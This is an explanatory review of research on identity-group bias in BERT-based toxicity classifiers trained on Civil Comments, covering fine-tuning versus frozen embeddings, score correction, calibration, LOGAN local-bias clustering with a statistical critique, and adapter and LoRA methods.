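Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned 14 pre-trained models, from ALBERT with 12 million weights to DeBERTa-large with 400 million. They used 1.44 million training comments from Civil Comments and, separately, 15,383 posts from HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They compared texts that mention any religion with texts that mention none, and did the same for race and for gender, which they defined to include sexual orientation. Their equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, whereas in the frozen-BERT experiments it was the sum of the two.

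The gap differed by 0.10 between the best and worst models on Civil Comments and by 0.15 on HateXplain, while balanced accuracy varied less. Larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but size accounted for only about 13% of the variation on Civil Comments (correlation −0.36) and 4% on HateXplain (−0.19). Even these weak correlations may not be due to size, because the models also differ in architecture and pre-training text.

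Baldini and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 11 random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training comments and the starting weights of the classification head, while the encoder starts from the same pre-trained weights each time. On Civil Comments, accuracy stayed near 95%, but the equalized-odds gap of a single model varied by up to 0.05 across seeds. On HateXplain, the gap for religion varied by 0.15 or more in several models. DeBERTa-large had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 to 0.80 in every run, but its gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, so it could rank among the fairest or the least fair models in the study depending on the seed.

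This variation between runs limits how small a difference any comparison of frozen and fine-tuned BERT can detect. If the 11 results roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 0.05 implies a standard deviation of about 0.016. Two equally fair methods, each trained once, could then differ by 0.045 by chance. With 11 runs of each, the averages would differ by only about 0.013. For a model as unstable as DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, single runs could differ by 0.17.

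The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. On Civil Comments, the gap for religion generally kept shrinking as Baldini and colleagues added data, even after accuracy had levelled off. A developer who stops collecting labels when accuracy stops rising may therefore miss further reductions in the gap. On HateXplain, the gap fluctuated without a clear trend, perhaps because the dataset is small.

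### Correcting the scores afterwards

Baldini and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps without retraining anything. Their main method, the Fair Score Transformer, adjusts a model's toxicity scores so that the average score for toxic texts is similar across groups, and likewise for harmless texts. It then applies a threshold to the new scores. They fitted it to the broad categories of religion, race and gender, and checked what happened to the subgroups inside them. These are the equalized-odds gaps for fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments:

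| Comments about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Any gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For religion, the method can halve the gap while lowering accuracy by about 2%, and it takes a minute or two on a laptop. Since it doesn't change the encoder or the head, much of the gap must depend on how the classifier turns scores into decisions. The gap for the broad gender category also halved, but nothing changed for LGBT people, so the gap for a category can shrink without any improvement for a subgroup within it.

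The Fair Score Transformer reduced the gaps less on HateXplain, and some reductions on the development data disappeared on the test data. An older method that changes some of the yes-or-no decisions at random shrank the gaps, but it lowered balanced accuracy by more than six points for some models.

The 0.20 for comments about Muslims isn't directly comparable with the 0.314 that Sattigeri and colleagues measured on frozen BERT, because the two papers define the gap differently. Baldini and colleagues report the larger of two differences, while Sattigeri and colleagues report their sum. If the larger difference is 0.20, the sum is between 0.20 and 0.40. The frozen result falls inside that range, so the two results don't show whether the frozen or the fine-tuned version treats comments about Muslims more evenly.

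### Missed abuse and false alarms

A single gap also doesn't show which type of error causes it. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* reports false positives and false negatives separately for fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and for three small language models given instructions but not trained on the toxicity labels. The test set, drawn from Civil Comments, has 1,000 comments for each group mentioned (Christians, Muslims and Jews). Each disparity below is the sum of the three groups' distances from their average, in percentage points.

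| Religion | Accuracy | Accuracy disparity | False positive disparity | False negative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 18.1 | 5.8 | 30.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 85.2% | 17.1 | 6.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 77.5% | 17.4 | 21.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 71.3% | 24.7 | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 66.3% | 26.8 | 42.1 | 3.0 |

BERT and Qwen3-4B have almost the same accuracy disparity for opposite reasons. The fine-tuned encoders' disparity comes mostly from missing more abuse of some religious groups than others, while the prompted models' disparity comes mostly from flagging harmless comments about some groups more often than others.

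Part of this contrast may reflect how readily each model labels text toxic. A classifier that rarely flags anything has a low false positive rate for every group, so those rates can't differ much between groups. The prompted models also differ from BERT in size, architecture and pre-training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. It does show that the type of error could change completely without this being visible from accuracy gaps alone.

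The researchers also replaced the identity words in each comment with words for another group and measured how much the prediction changed. For BERT and religion, the average change was only 1.3 percentage points. The large differences in missed abuse therefore probably have less to do with the words "Muslim" or "Jewish" themselves than with how people insult each group. Predictions for borderline comments could still have changed a lot, since this figure is an average over all comments.

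The paper repeats the test on data it calls Jigsaw, but those comments come from the same Civil Comments archive. BERT's gap between religious groups was again larger for false negatives (21.5) than for false positives (5.2). For race, the difference in false negative rates between comments about Black and white people fell from 10.0 points to 0.7. The second test set had only 400 comments per racial group, so sampling could explain much of that drop.

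### Ranking and calibration in 2026

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. The overall AUC was 0.940, but subgroup AUC ranged from 0.756 for comments about Black people to 0.933 for comments about Christians. The five groups with the lowest subgroup AUC were the same as in Bikkanur and Zorian's experiment seven years earlier. Compared with comments that mention no identity, the error rate was 19.9 points higher for comments about white people, 16.7 for Black people, 9.3 for Muslims and 3.6 for women. Surana doesn't split the errors into false positives and false negatives, so some of these gaps could come from differences in the share of toxic comments in each group.

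Surana's main addition is calibration, or how closely the scores match the actual share of toxic comments. About 70% of comments scored 0.7 should be toxic, for example. Surana sorted the comments into 15 bands by score and averaged the differences between the predicted and actual share of toxic comments. The average difference was 0.010 for comments without identity mentions, but between 0.039 and 0.144 for the eight identity groups.

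Surana concludes that the model is badly calibrated for every group, but sample size may account for much of the difference between groups. The test set has 18,217 comments without identity mentions and only 83 about Jews, which leaves five or six per band. With so few comments, even perfectly calibrated scores would produce sizeable calibration errors by chance. The smallest group has the largest calibration error, and the three largest groups have the three smallest. Surana's confidence intervals don't correct for this, because resampling a small group keeps the same upward bias.

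Two attempts to correct the training had mixed effects. Reweighting gave more weight to comments from rare combinations of identity and label, while Group DRO kept raising the weight of whichever combination had the highest loss. Both raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities and lowered BNSP AUC wherever Surana could measure it, while subgroup AUC stayed about the same. The models therefore scored identity comments lower relative to other comments but got no better at telling abuse from harmless mentions. Reweighting also produced more confident mistakes, with the share of harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9 rising from 0.5% to 10.4%.

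Sending uncertain cases to human moderators helped some groups more than others. When Surana set aside the 20% of comments the ordinary model was least confident about, the model's overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 1.26%. The extra error fell to 0.8 points for comments about Muslims but was still 13.5 points for comments about white people.

### The closest studies to a direct comparison

There still appears to be no published study that makes the full comparison, but two come close.

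In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used BERT-tiny, a much smaller version of BERT, on Civil Comments. They trained a linear head on frozen embeddings and also fine-tuned the whole model, with ten seeds and several training methods, and recorded the results after every pass through the data. With frozen embeddings, the model with the best overall performance was also close to the best on worst-group accuracy. With fine-tuning, the two measures usually peaked at different times and then declined, so a developer who picks the fine-tuned model with the best overall accuracy may miss the one with the best worst-group accuracy. The results appear only as plots, however, and worst-group accuracy doesn't show how the other groups fared.

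Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, come closer to measuring gaps between groups. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate speech dataset, with a penalty that made its predictions depend less on identity words. They then attached a new head and trained on a second dataset without a fairness correction, either freezing the encoder or fine-tuning it further. One dataset came from Gab and the other from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and they ran the experiment in both orders.

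| Second dataset | Encoder | F1 | False positive gap on template sentences | Harmless news sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Frozen | 45.4 | 7.8 | 15.6% |
| Gab | Fine-tuned | 49.9 | 12.2 | 24.7% |
| Stormfront | Frozen | 47.3 | 8.2 | 35.4% |
| Stormfront | Fine-tuned | 56.4 | 6.9 | 18.8% |

The false positive gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The news sentences come from the *New York Times*, and each mentions one of 25 groups. Freezing gave fairer results on Gab and less fair results on Stormfront. A third test used tweets in African American English, all of which Jin and colleagues counted as harmless. The frozen model flagged 35% of them, and the fine-tuned model flagged 19%.

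The evidence against freezing is stronger than the evidence for it. On Gab, the frozen encoder's advantages are less than two standard deviations of the fine-tuned results, whereas on Stormfront its disadvantage on news sentences is about 15. Jin and colleagues had expected freezing to preserve the earlier correction. They suggest that a frozen encoder relies on simple, misleading cues because it is less flexible. However, their frozen encoder had already been trained on hate speech labels, so its results may not apply to BERT as Google released it.

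*Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) provides a smaller piece of evidence from older networks, which it tested with either frozen or trainable word vectors. Freezing the vectors lowered AUC by 0.36% on average and a combined fairness score by 0.48%. The two scores mostly rose and fell together, so the loss of fairness may only reflect the loss of accuracy.

### How to run the missing experiment

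Civil Comments has the labels and identity annotations that a direct comparison needs. Researchers would train frozen and fine-tuned versions of BERT-base on the same comments, with the same type of head and the same seeds, using at least ten seeds given the variation that Baldini and colleagues found. Both versions should average the token vectors instead of using the marker's vector. Training a new head on each fine-tuned model's embeddings, as Kramp and colleagues did for native languages, would also help show how much of any change comes from the encoder.

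Fine-tuning will almost certainly make the classifier more accurate, and better overall performance can look like less bias, as the results from Nanda and colleagues illustrate. One solution is to save the model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and compare the frozen classifier with the saved version that matches its overall balanced accuracy. The comparison should also include the finished model, since that is the one a website would use.

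The thresholds also need to be chosen carefully, because if one classifier flags more comments than the other, its false positive gaps can be larger. Researchers could remove that difference by setting the thresholds so that both classifiers flag the same share of all harmless comments. They could then report false positive and false negative rates for every group, along with the number of comments behind each rate. They could also use the same predictions to look for local gaps, which can cancel out over the whole test set.

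The test set has to be large, mainly because toxic comments are scarce. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of the toxic comments about each of two groups. Measuring the difference between their false negative rates to within five points requires about 670 toxic comments per group. Given how often comments about each group are toxic in Civil Comments, that means around 2,400 comments about gay people and 4,900 about women. Surana's test set had 129 comments about gay people, while Bikkanur and Zorian's had 2,223, which is nearly enough.

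If both error gaps shrank at matched accuracy, fine-tuning itself would be responsible. If they shrank only in the finished model, the likely cause would be better overall performance, which other improvements to the classifier might also provide. If the false positive gap shrank but the false negative gap grew, fine-tuning would have made moderation fairer to people who mention a group in harmless comments, but less fair to people targeted by abusive comments.

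## One fine-tuned classifier examined in two embedding spaces

The accuracy gap between two groups can be small across a whole test set because larger gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A classifier might do worse on comments about Black people when the subject is politics, and worse on comments about white people when the subject is crime. In *LOGAN*, Zhao and Chang (2020) looked for such local gaps by clustering similar test comments and comparing the groups' accuracy within each cluster.

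The classifier is a BERT model fine-tuned on 204,000 comments from Civil Comments. It was 90.2% accurate on 97,320 other comments from the same dataset. Accuracy was lower on the comments studied further: 80.8% for those that mention white people, 76.0% for Black people, 79.8% for men and 81.6% for women. The global gap was therefore 4.8 points for race and 1.8 for gender.

Zhao and Chang then clustered the test comments twice, first with embeddings from BERT as Google released it and then with embeddings from their fine-tuned BERT. It is easy to mistake the two sets of results for a comparison between a frozen and a fine-tuned classifier. The classifier is the same fine-tuned BERT throughout, and only the embeddings that define the clusters change. The global gaps can't change either, because every prediction stays the same. Adding up the clusters in the published tables gives 773 correct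 predictions for the 957 comments about white people and 335 for the 441 about Black people, in both spaces. (One table lists 221 comments about white people in a cluster that must contain 211, since no whole number of correct predictions out of 221 gives the printed accuracy.)

### How LOGAN forms its clusters

The definition of a local gap starts from a point c in the embedding space. Take the test comments within a chosen distance of c, and compare accuracy on those that mention group A with accuracy on those that mention group B. The classifier has a local gap around c if the difference exceeds a threshold ε:

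|Acc(A near c) − Acc(B near c)| > ε

The same definition works with false positive rates or AUC in place of accuracy.

To find such regions, Zhao and Chang modified K-Means, a standard clustering method. K-Means starts with k centres, assigns every comment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its comments, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. This reduces the total squared distance between the comments and their centres:

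L_c = Σⱼ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of comment i, μⱼ is the centre of cluster j, and Cᵢⱼ is 1 if the comment belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. LOGAN adds a second term, the negative sum of the squared accuracy gaps:

L_b = − Σⱼ [ Acc(A in j) − Acc(B in j) ]²

LOGAN then minimises L_c + λL_b. Larger accuracy gaps between the two groups within clusters lower this total, so LOGAN can produce slightly looser clusters when that widens the gaps. A higher λ gives the gaps more weight relative to cluster tightness, and λ = 0 gives ordinary K-Means.

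In describing the assignment step, the paper mentions only the distance to the centres. The gap term is presumably used there too, since the procedure would otherwise be plain K-Means. Zhao and Chang's released code replaces parts of the K-Means routine in scikit-learn, a software library.

They started with ten clusters and merged small ones into their nearest neighbours until every cluster had at least 20 comments or only five clusters remained. They counted a local gap only if the cluster had at least 20 comments from each group. This minimum is low, because with 20 comments per group and an accuracy of 80% for both, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 12.6 points.

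A cluster counted as biased if its gap reached 5 points. Zhao and Chang chose that threshold by splitting the comments at random into two groups five times. The average gap between the groups plus one standard deviation was about 5 points. They tried four values of λ, from 1 to 100, and kept the one that produced the largest number of biased clusters.

### The same predictions in two spaces

A classifier's local bias profile lists the size and direction of its local gap in each cluster. The table summarises the profiles that Zhao and Chang found. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy for either group in any cluster.

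| Groups and method | Space used for clustering | Clusters with a gap of at least 5 points | Largest gap | Range of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, K-Means | Pre-trained | 5 of 8 | 22.1 | 54% to 88% |
| Race, K-Means | Fine-tuned | 3 of 7 | 17.5 | 48% to 97% |
| Race, LOGAN | Pre-trained | 6 of 8 | 21.5 | 55% to 86% |
| Race, LOGAN | Fine-tuned | 8 of 9 | 36.5 | 32% to 100% |
| Gender, K-Means | Pre-trained | 3 of 10 | 12.6 | 70% to 91% |
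| Gender, K-Means | Fine-tuned | 2 of 10 | 8.4 | 26% to 100% |
| Gender, LOGAN | Pre-trained | 7 of 7 | 23.1 | 57% to 85% |
| Gender, LOGAN | Fine-tuned | 8 of 10 | 32.9 | 20% to 100% |

Moving to the fine-tuned space makes the gaps fewer and smaller under K-Means, but it makes the largest gaps much larger under LOGAN. The classifier's predictions are the same in both spaces, yet someone who saw only the K-Means results could conclude that it is more even-handed than it first appeared, and someone who saw only the LOGAN results could conclude the opposite.

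The directions change too. With K-Means in the pre-trained space, four of the five large race gaps are at the expense of comments about Black people. With LOGAN in the fine-tuned space, accuracy is higher for comments about Black people in six clusters and lower in three:

| Cluster | Correct on comments about white people | Correct on comments about Black people | White minus Black, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
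| 0 | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 57 of 59 (96.6%) | −34.1 |
| 1 | 41 of 68 (60.3%) | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | −21.9 |
| 2 | 45 of 77 (58.4%) | 25 of 29 (86.2%) | −27.8 |
| 3 | 48 of 65 (73.8%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | −26.2 |
| 4 | 52 of 82 (63.4%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | −26.9 |
| 5 | 423 of 466 (90.8%) | 88 of 92 (95.7%) | −4.9 |
| 6 | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 31 of 63 (49.2%) | +36.5 |
| 7 | 87 of 88 (98.9%) | 23 of 27 (85.2%) | +13.7 |
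| 8 | 32 of 52 (61.5%) | 25 of 77 (32.5%) | +29.1 |

The same cluster number refers to different sets of comments in the two embedding spaces, so the tables can't show that a gap "reversed" for any particular set of comments.

### Clusters of similar topics and clusters of similar scores

K-Means in the fine-tuned space produces one gender cluster with 99.2% accuracy for both men and women, and another with 26.2% for men and 31.9% for women. Accuracy varies far less between clusters in the pre-trained space. Zhao and Chang don't explain this difference, so the explanation below is an inference from how fine-tuning works.

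If fine-tuning separates the labels here as Zhou and Srikumar found on other tasks, it moves toxic comments away from harmless ones. Zhao and Chang clustered embeddings from the second-to-last layer, which is followed only by the last layer and the classification head. Comments that lie close together there will usually get similar toxicity scores. K-Means then groups comments largely by predicted class and the classifier's confidence, and much less by topic.

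This would explain the clusters at 99%, which presumably contain comments that the classifier confidently and correctly passes as harmless. The clusters far below 50% need a further step, because a classifier with well-calibrated scores should be right at least half the time even on its least certain decisions. The training data offers a likely reason. Zhao and Chang reduced it to make it less imbalanced. If that raised the toxic share from 8% to about 50%, the classifier learned from data in which the odds of a comment being toxic were 11.5 times higher than in normal Civil Comments data. A test comment with a score of 0.8 would then be toxic only about 26% of the time:

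(0.8 / 0.2) ÷ 11.5 ≈ 0.35, and 0.35 / 1.35 ≈ 0.26

The cluster at 26.2% and 31.9% may well consist of moderately confident flags, most of them wrong. The overall accuracy of 90.2% is consistent with this, since a classifier that never flagged anything would get 92% on the full dataset.

If this is right, a local gap in the pre-trained space compares comments about different groups that are similar in wording and topic, while a local gap in the fine-tuned space compares comments that the classifier scores about equally. The gap in the fine-tuned space therefore shows whether the classifier is right equally often across groups when its scores are similar, which is closer to the calibration measure in Surana's study than to a gap within a topic.

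The K-Means results for race support this reading. A global gap can arise because accuracy differs between the groups inside clusters, or because one group has a larger share of its comments in clusters where accuracy is low for both. The first part is the sum of the local gaps, each weighted by the average of the two groups' shares in that cluster, and the second part is the remainder. In the pre-trained space, differences inside clusters contribute 5.7 points and the distribution of comments over clusters subtracts 0.9, giving the global gap of 4.8. In the fine-tuned space, differences inside clusters contribute only 1.7 points, and the distribution contributes the other 3.1.

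Within the same part of the fine-tuned space, the classifier is almost as accurate on comments about Black people as on comments about white people. But a smaller share of the comments about Black people are in parts that are easy to classify. The two clusters with accuracy of at least 89% for both groups hold 48% of the comments about white people and 40% of those about Black people. Another reason plain K-Means finds so few large gaps in this space is that accuracy near 100% leaves little room for one.

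Researchers looking for groups of errors generally have to decide how to represent the texts. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) group test examples by which training examples affected their predictions. They show that examples in these groups tend to share both the true and the predicted label. This helps researchers find errors with a common cause in the training data, but makes it harder to compare groups within a topic. Fine-tuned embeddings probably have a similar effect, grouping texts by predicted label.

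### Small clusters and the largest of eight gaps

The 22.1-point race gap under K-Means is the most striking result in the pre-trained space, and it rests on 26 comments about Black people. The classifier got 14 of them right. Had it got three more right, the gap would have been about half as large. This table adds a standard error for each cluster, calculated from the published counts:

| Cluster | Comments about white people | Comments about Black people | White minus Black | Standard error |
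|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 26 | +22.1 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 116 | 41 | +10.3 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 96 | 53 | +16.5 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 128 | 59 | −0.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 81 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 192 | 75 | +8.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 122 | 66 | −1.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 63 | 40 | −5.2 | 9.0 |

The gap of 22.1 points, with a standard error of 10.6, is the largest of eight, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually exaggerated. It would just reach conventional significance if it were the only comparison. The simplest adjustment for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With eight clusters, the gap would have to be about 29 points to be significant.

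Zhao and Chang found gaps above the 5-point threshold in five of the eight clusters, but the standard error is at least 5 points in every cluster. The threshold came from random splits of a much larger set of comments, where chance gaps are smaller. If the classifier treated both groups equally in every cluster, chance alone would still produce nearly four gaps above 5 points. If it had the same 4.8-point gap in every cluster, between four and five would exceed the threshold.

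A standard test of whether the eight gaps differ gives a chi-square of 9.8 on 7 degrees of freedom, or a p-value of about 0.2. For K-Means in the fine-tuned space, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3. Either profile could therefore come from a classifier whose race gap is the same everywhere. The tests are weak with so few comments, so real local differences may still exist.

The global race gap is also uncertain. Its standard error is 2.4 points, half the size of the gap, and Zhao and Chang mention one random split of the comments that produced a gap of 2.4 points. The global gender gap is 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, so it could easily be zero.

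The gender results give the strongest evidence for a local gap under K-Means, even though the gap is smaller. In one cluster in the pre-trained embedding space, accuracy was 70.2% on 124 comments about men and 82.8% on 244 comments about women. This gap of 12.6 points has a standard error of 4.8 points, which puts it 2.6 standard errors from zero. It narrowly misses significance after a Bonferroni correction for ten clusters.

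### How searching for gaps creates them

Unlike K-Means, LOGAN uses information about which predictions are correct to form its clusters, then reports the gaps on the same comments. The standard error formula assumes that the clusters were not selected for their gaps, so it does not apply to LOGAN's. Little can therefore be concluded from the 36.5-point gap being over four standard errors from zero by that formula.

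The large accuracy gaps for race in the fine-tuned space seem to arise because LOGAN mostly put the two groups' errors in different clusters. The classifier made 106 errors on the 441 comments about Black people. Clusters 6 to 8 contain 88 of those errors but only 167 of the comments, so accuracy on comments about Black people is 47% there and 93% in the other clusters. The same three clusters contain just 26 of the 184 errors on comments about white people.

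The pre-trained space shows a similar pattern for gender. Two of the seven clusters hold 1,413 of the roughly 1,675 comments about women, and the classifier's accuracy on these is 85%. Its accuracy on the remaining 262, which are spread over the other five clusters, is 63%. For comments about men, accuracy is 79.8% in both sets of clusters. Under plain K-Means, accuracy on comments about women is at least 74% in every cluster in this space. Real differences between topics could contribute to this pattern, but a search for gaps would also produce it by sorting random errors into the same clusters.

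The objective favors small subgroups because moving one misclassified comment changes a small group's accuracy more than a large group's. In every fine-tuned race cluster with a gap above 20 points, one of the groups has 24 to 52 comments.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, studied the same danger in a different clustering tool, which repeatedly splits the cluster where a chosen fairness measure varies most. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 observations each, with five clusters that had no true differences in the measure. When they compared the clusters on the data used to find them, substantial differences appeared anyway, but these vanished on held-out data. When they also applied a Bonferroni correction, the false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%, although the test missed more real differences.

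With enough data, a real difference can still appear in held-out testing. Holstege and colleagues applied this kind of testing to an algorithm that Dutch officials used to decide which students to check for misuse of grants. In 42,920 held-out cases from 2014, the algorithm labeled 49.5% of the 6,914 students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. By contrast, Zhao and Chang's central race cluster had 26 comments about Black people, and splitting the data in half would leave about 13.

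Zhao and Chang report that LOGAN's clusters are nearly as compact as those of K-Means. For race in the pre-trained space, the total squared distance was only 0.2% higher than with K-Means, while the share of comments in biased clusters rose from 58.2% to 71.8%. This small increase in distance doesn't rule out selection, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions many comments lie almost equally far from several centres, and moving them between clusters barely changes the total. Zhao and Chang don't report the change in distance for the fine-tuned space, where the gaps grew most.

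### White supremacy, abortion and other topics

To find out what the clusters were about, Zhao and Chang ran a topic model, which picks out words that tend to occur together, and removed words for the racial groups. Among the race clusters in the pre-trained embedding space, the LOGAN cluster with the largest gap had leading words that included "trump", "supremacist", "kkk", "racist", "voters" and "bannon". The K-Means cluster with the largest gap had nearly the same list, plus "nazi" and "hate". The clusters with the smallest gaps had mostly general words such as "people", "think", "good" and "point".

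A toxicity classifier could plausibly struggle with comments about white supremacy because people who condemn the Ku Klux Klan use many of the same words as people who support it. The word "white" in "white supremacist" also probably places many comments in the white subgroup even if they are about racism against Black people. The two racial subgroups may therefore contain quite different kinds of comment within this cluster. A difference in their shares of toxic comments could also produce part of the accuracy gap, as it can over the whole test set.

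Zhao and Chang partly addressed this with other measures. The gap in false positive rates was also larger in LOGAN's first three race clusters than across the whole test set. The largest local gap in subgroup AUC was 0.157 under K-Means and 0.153 under LOGAN, compared with 0.024 globally. These figures make a simple difference in the share of toxic comments a less likely explanation, but they come from the same small clusters, and AUC depends heavily on how many toxic comments a cluster has.

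Zhao and Chang also selected similar comments in a much simpler way, by taking those that contain the word "racist". Among these comments, the accuracy gap between the two racial groups was 19 points. This set has the advantage that no clustering algorithm chose it by its errors, but Zhao and Chang don't say how many comments it contains or whether they tried other words.

In the K-Means cluster with the 12.6-point gender gap, accuracy was lower on comments about men. The cluster's leading words included "children", "abortion", "priests" and "church", so comments about abuse by priests might be part of the reason, although the word list alone isn't enough to confirm it. The leading words are less informative for the LOGAN clusters. "Abortion" is among them both in the cluster with the largest gender gap, 23.1 points, and in the one with the smallest, 5.0 points. These two clusters share 14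 of their roughly 20 leading words, including "people", "trump" and "right", so topic seems to explain little of why one gap is over four times the other. This would be expected if LOGAN formed these clusters more by errors than by subject.

Zhao and Chang list no topic words for clusters in the fine-tuned space. Such lists would directly test whether those clusters follow confidence more than topic. If they do, the topic words should differ little between confident and uncertain clusters, apart from insults and slurs.

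*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) supports the idea that errors concentrate in particular discussions. It examined toxicity classifiers on reply threads from Civil Comments and found that false positives cluster both within and between articles. Comments that mention an identity group had up to 3.6 times the usual false positive rate, but they did not cause the clustering. Excluding reply links that involve such mentions changed the clustering measure by at most 7%. So topic or context matters to where a classifier goes wrong, but errors can cluster locally without involving identity groups.

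### A medical version that accounts for severity

Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, adapted the method to hospital patients. Zhao and Chang are among the co-authors. The classifier predicted which patients would die in hospital, using clinical notes and measurements from intensive care. If patients with diabetes are more seriously ill than the others in a cluster, their deaths may be harder to predict for reasons that have little to do with diabetes. The new version, SLOGAN, therefore adds a third term:

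L_c + λL_b + γL_s

L_s is the squared difference between the two groups' severity scores in each cluster, added up over the clusters, and γ sets its weight. The severity score, SOFA, measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. As printed, the formula compares the groups' total scores and not their averages, so it also penalises a cluster in which one group simply has more patients. (In this paper λ is zero or negative, which presumably reflects a different sign convention for the gap term.)

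Accuracy was 75.0% for patients with diabetes and 84.1% for those without, a global gap of 9.1 points. The largest local gap was 20.0 points with K-Means, 28.0 with LOGAN and 37.1 with SLOGAN. Ovalle and colleagues note that the SLOGAN cluster had more patients with other chronic illnesses and fewer English speakers than the rest, in line with known health inequalities. Words related to severe infections were also prominent in the cluster's notes.

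The sample is even smaller than for toxicity. The test set had 309 patients, and SLOGAN's two biased clusters held 15.4% of them, or about 48. In a cluster of 24 patients, half with diabetes, a gap of this size would have a standard error of about 16 points. Ovalle and colleagues also chose λ and γ to produce the largest local gaps, so selection affects these results even more directly than the toxicity results. The steady rise from 20.0 to 37.1 may partly reflect how extensively each method searches for large gaps.

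A term like the severity term could still be useful for toxicity if it required the share of toxic comments to be about equal for both groups in each cluster. A local accuracy gap would then reflect the classifier's error rates more closely.

### Keeping the clusters fixed

These results do not show whether fine-tuning shrinks local gaps or moves them to other topics, because Zhao and Chang did not examine a frozen classifier. Their method could help answer the question if researchers compared the frozen and fine-tuned classifiers on the same clusters. If each classifier's own embeddings defined the clusters, the profile could change simply because the comments were regrouped, as it did here.

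One way to avoid that is to match clusters across spaces. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) did this for 29 versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. They clustered the same images separately in each model's embedding space, then kept only sets of at least 100 images that stayed together in all 29. This left five groups with recognisable themes such as sport, music and guitars.

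The models' overall bias poorly predicted their bias within most of these groups. For gender, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on images with watermarks but between −0.12 and 0.29 on the other four groups, and none of those four correlations was statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on images with guitars. The images in each group were the same for every model, so regrouping can't explain these differences, but noise could.

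A simpler option is to use a third encoder that neither classifier relies on. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) use one to find groups of errors. They determine which examples are neighbours using embeddings from a separate pre-trained model, and take only the losses from the classifier under study. Their algorithm then searches for a set of examples with high losses and many neighbour links to each other. Like LOGAN, it would need held-out data because it looks for errors.

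Plain K-Means on such outside embeddings would be enough to compare frozen and fine-tuned BERT. Researchers could form the clusters without using either classifier's predictions, then calculate both profiles on the same comments. At an accuracy of 80%, measuring a local gap to within 10 points takes about 128 comments from each group in each cluster. Eight clusters would need roughly 1,000 comments per group if the comments were spread evenly, and more in practice. Bikkanur and Zorian's test set had 2,959 comments about Black people, nearly seven times as many as Zhao and Chang's.

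## Updating only a small part of the encoder

Adapters and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that keep BERT's own weights fixed and train a small number of new weights inside the encoder. They fall between frozen embeddings and full fine-tuning, so comparing all three can indirectly test whether updating the encoder is enough to reduce the gaps between groups. If it is, the gaps should shrink steadily as developers update more of the encoder.

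### How adapters and LoRA change the encoder

An adapter is a tiny network inside each layer. It compresses a token's vector h from 768 numbers to, for example, 48, applies a simple non-linear function σ, expands the result back to 768 numbers, and adds it to the original vector:

h′ = h + U σ(D h)

D has 48 rows and 768 columns, and U has 768 rows and 48 columns. One adapter of this size in each of BERT-base's 12 layers adds about 895,000 weights, less than 1% of the encoder's 110 million.

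LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, corrects the encoder's weight matrices instead. Full fine-tuning replaces a pre-trained matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW can be anything. LoRA only allows a ΔW that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is called the rank. Training changes A and B but not W. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the output. At rank 16, the correction can therefore depend on only 16 combinations of the 768 input numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained encoder.

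Developers often apply LoRA to just two matrices in each layer, both of which help determine what information from other tokens goes into each token's vector. In BERT-base, each of these matrices has 589,824 weights, and a rank-16 correction to it has 24,576. The corrections to all 24 matrices together have as many weights as one original matrix.

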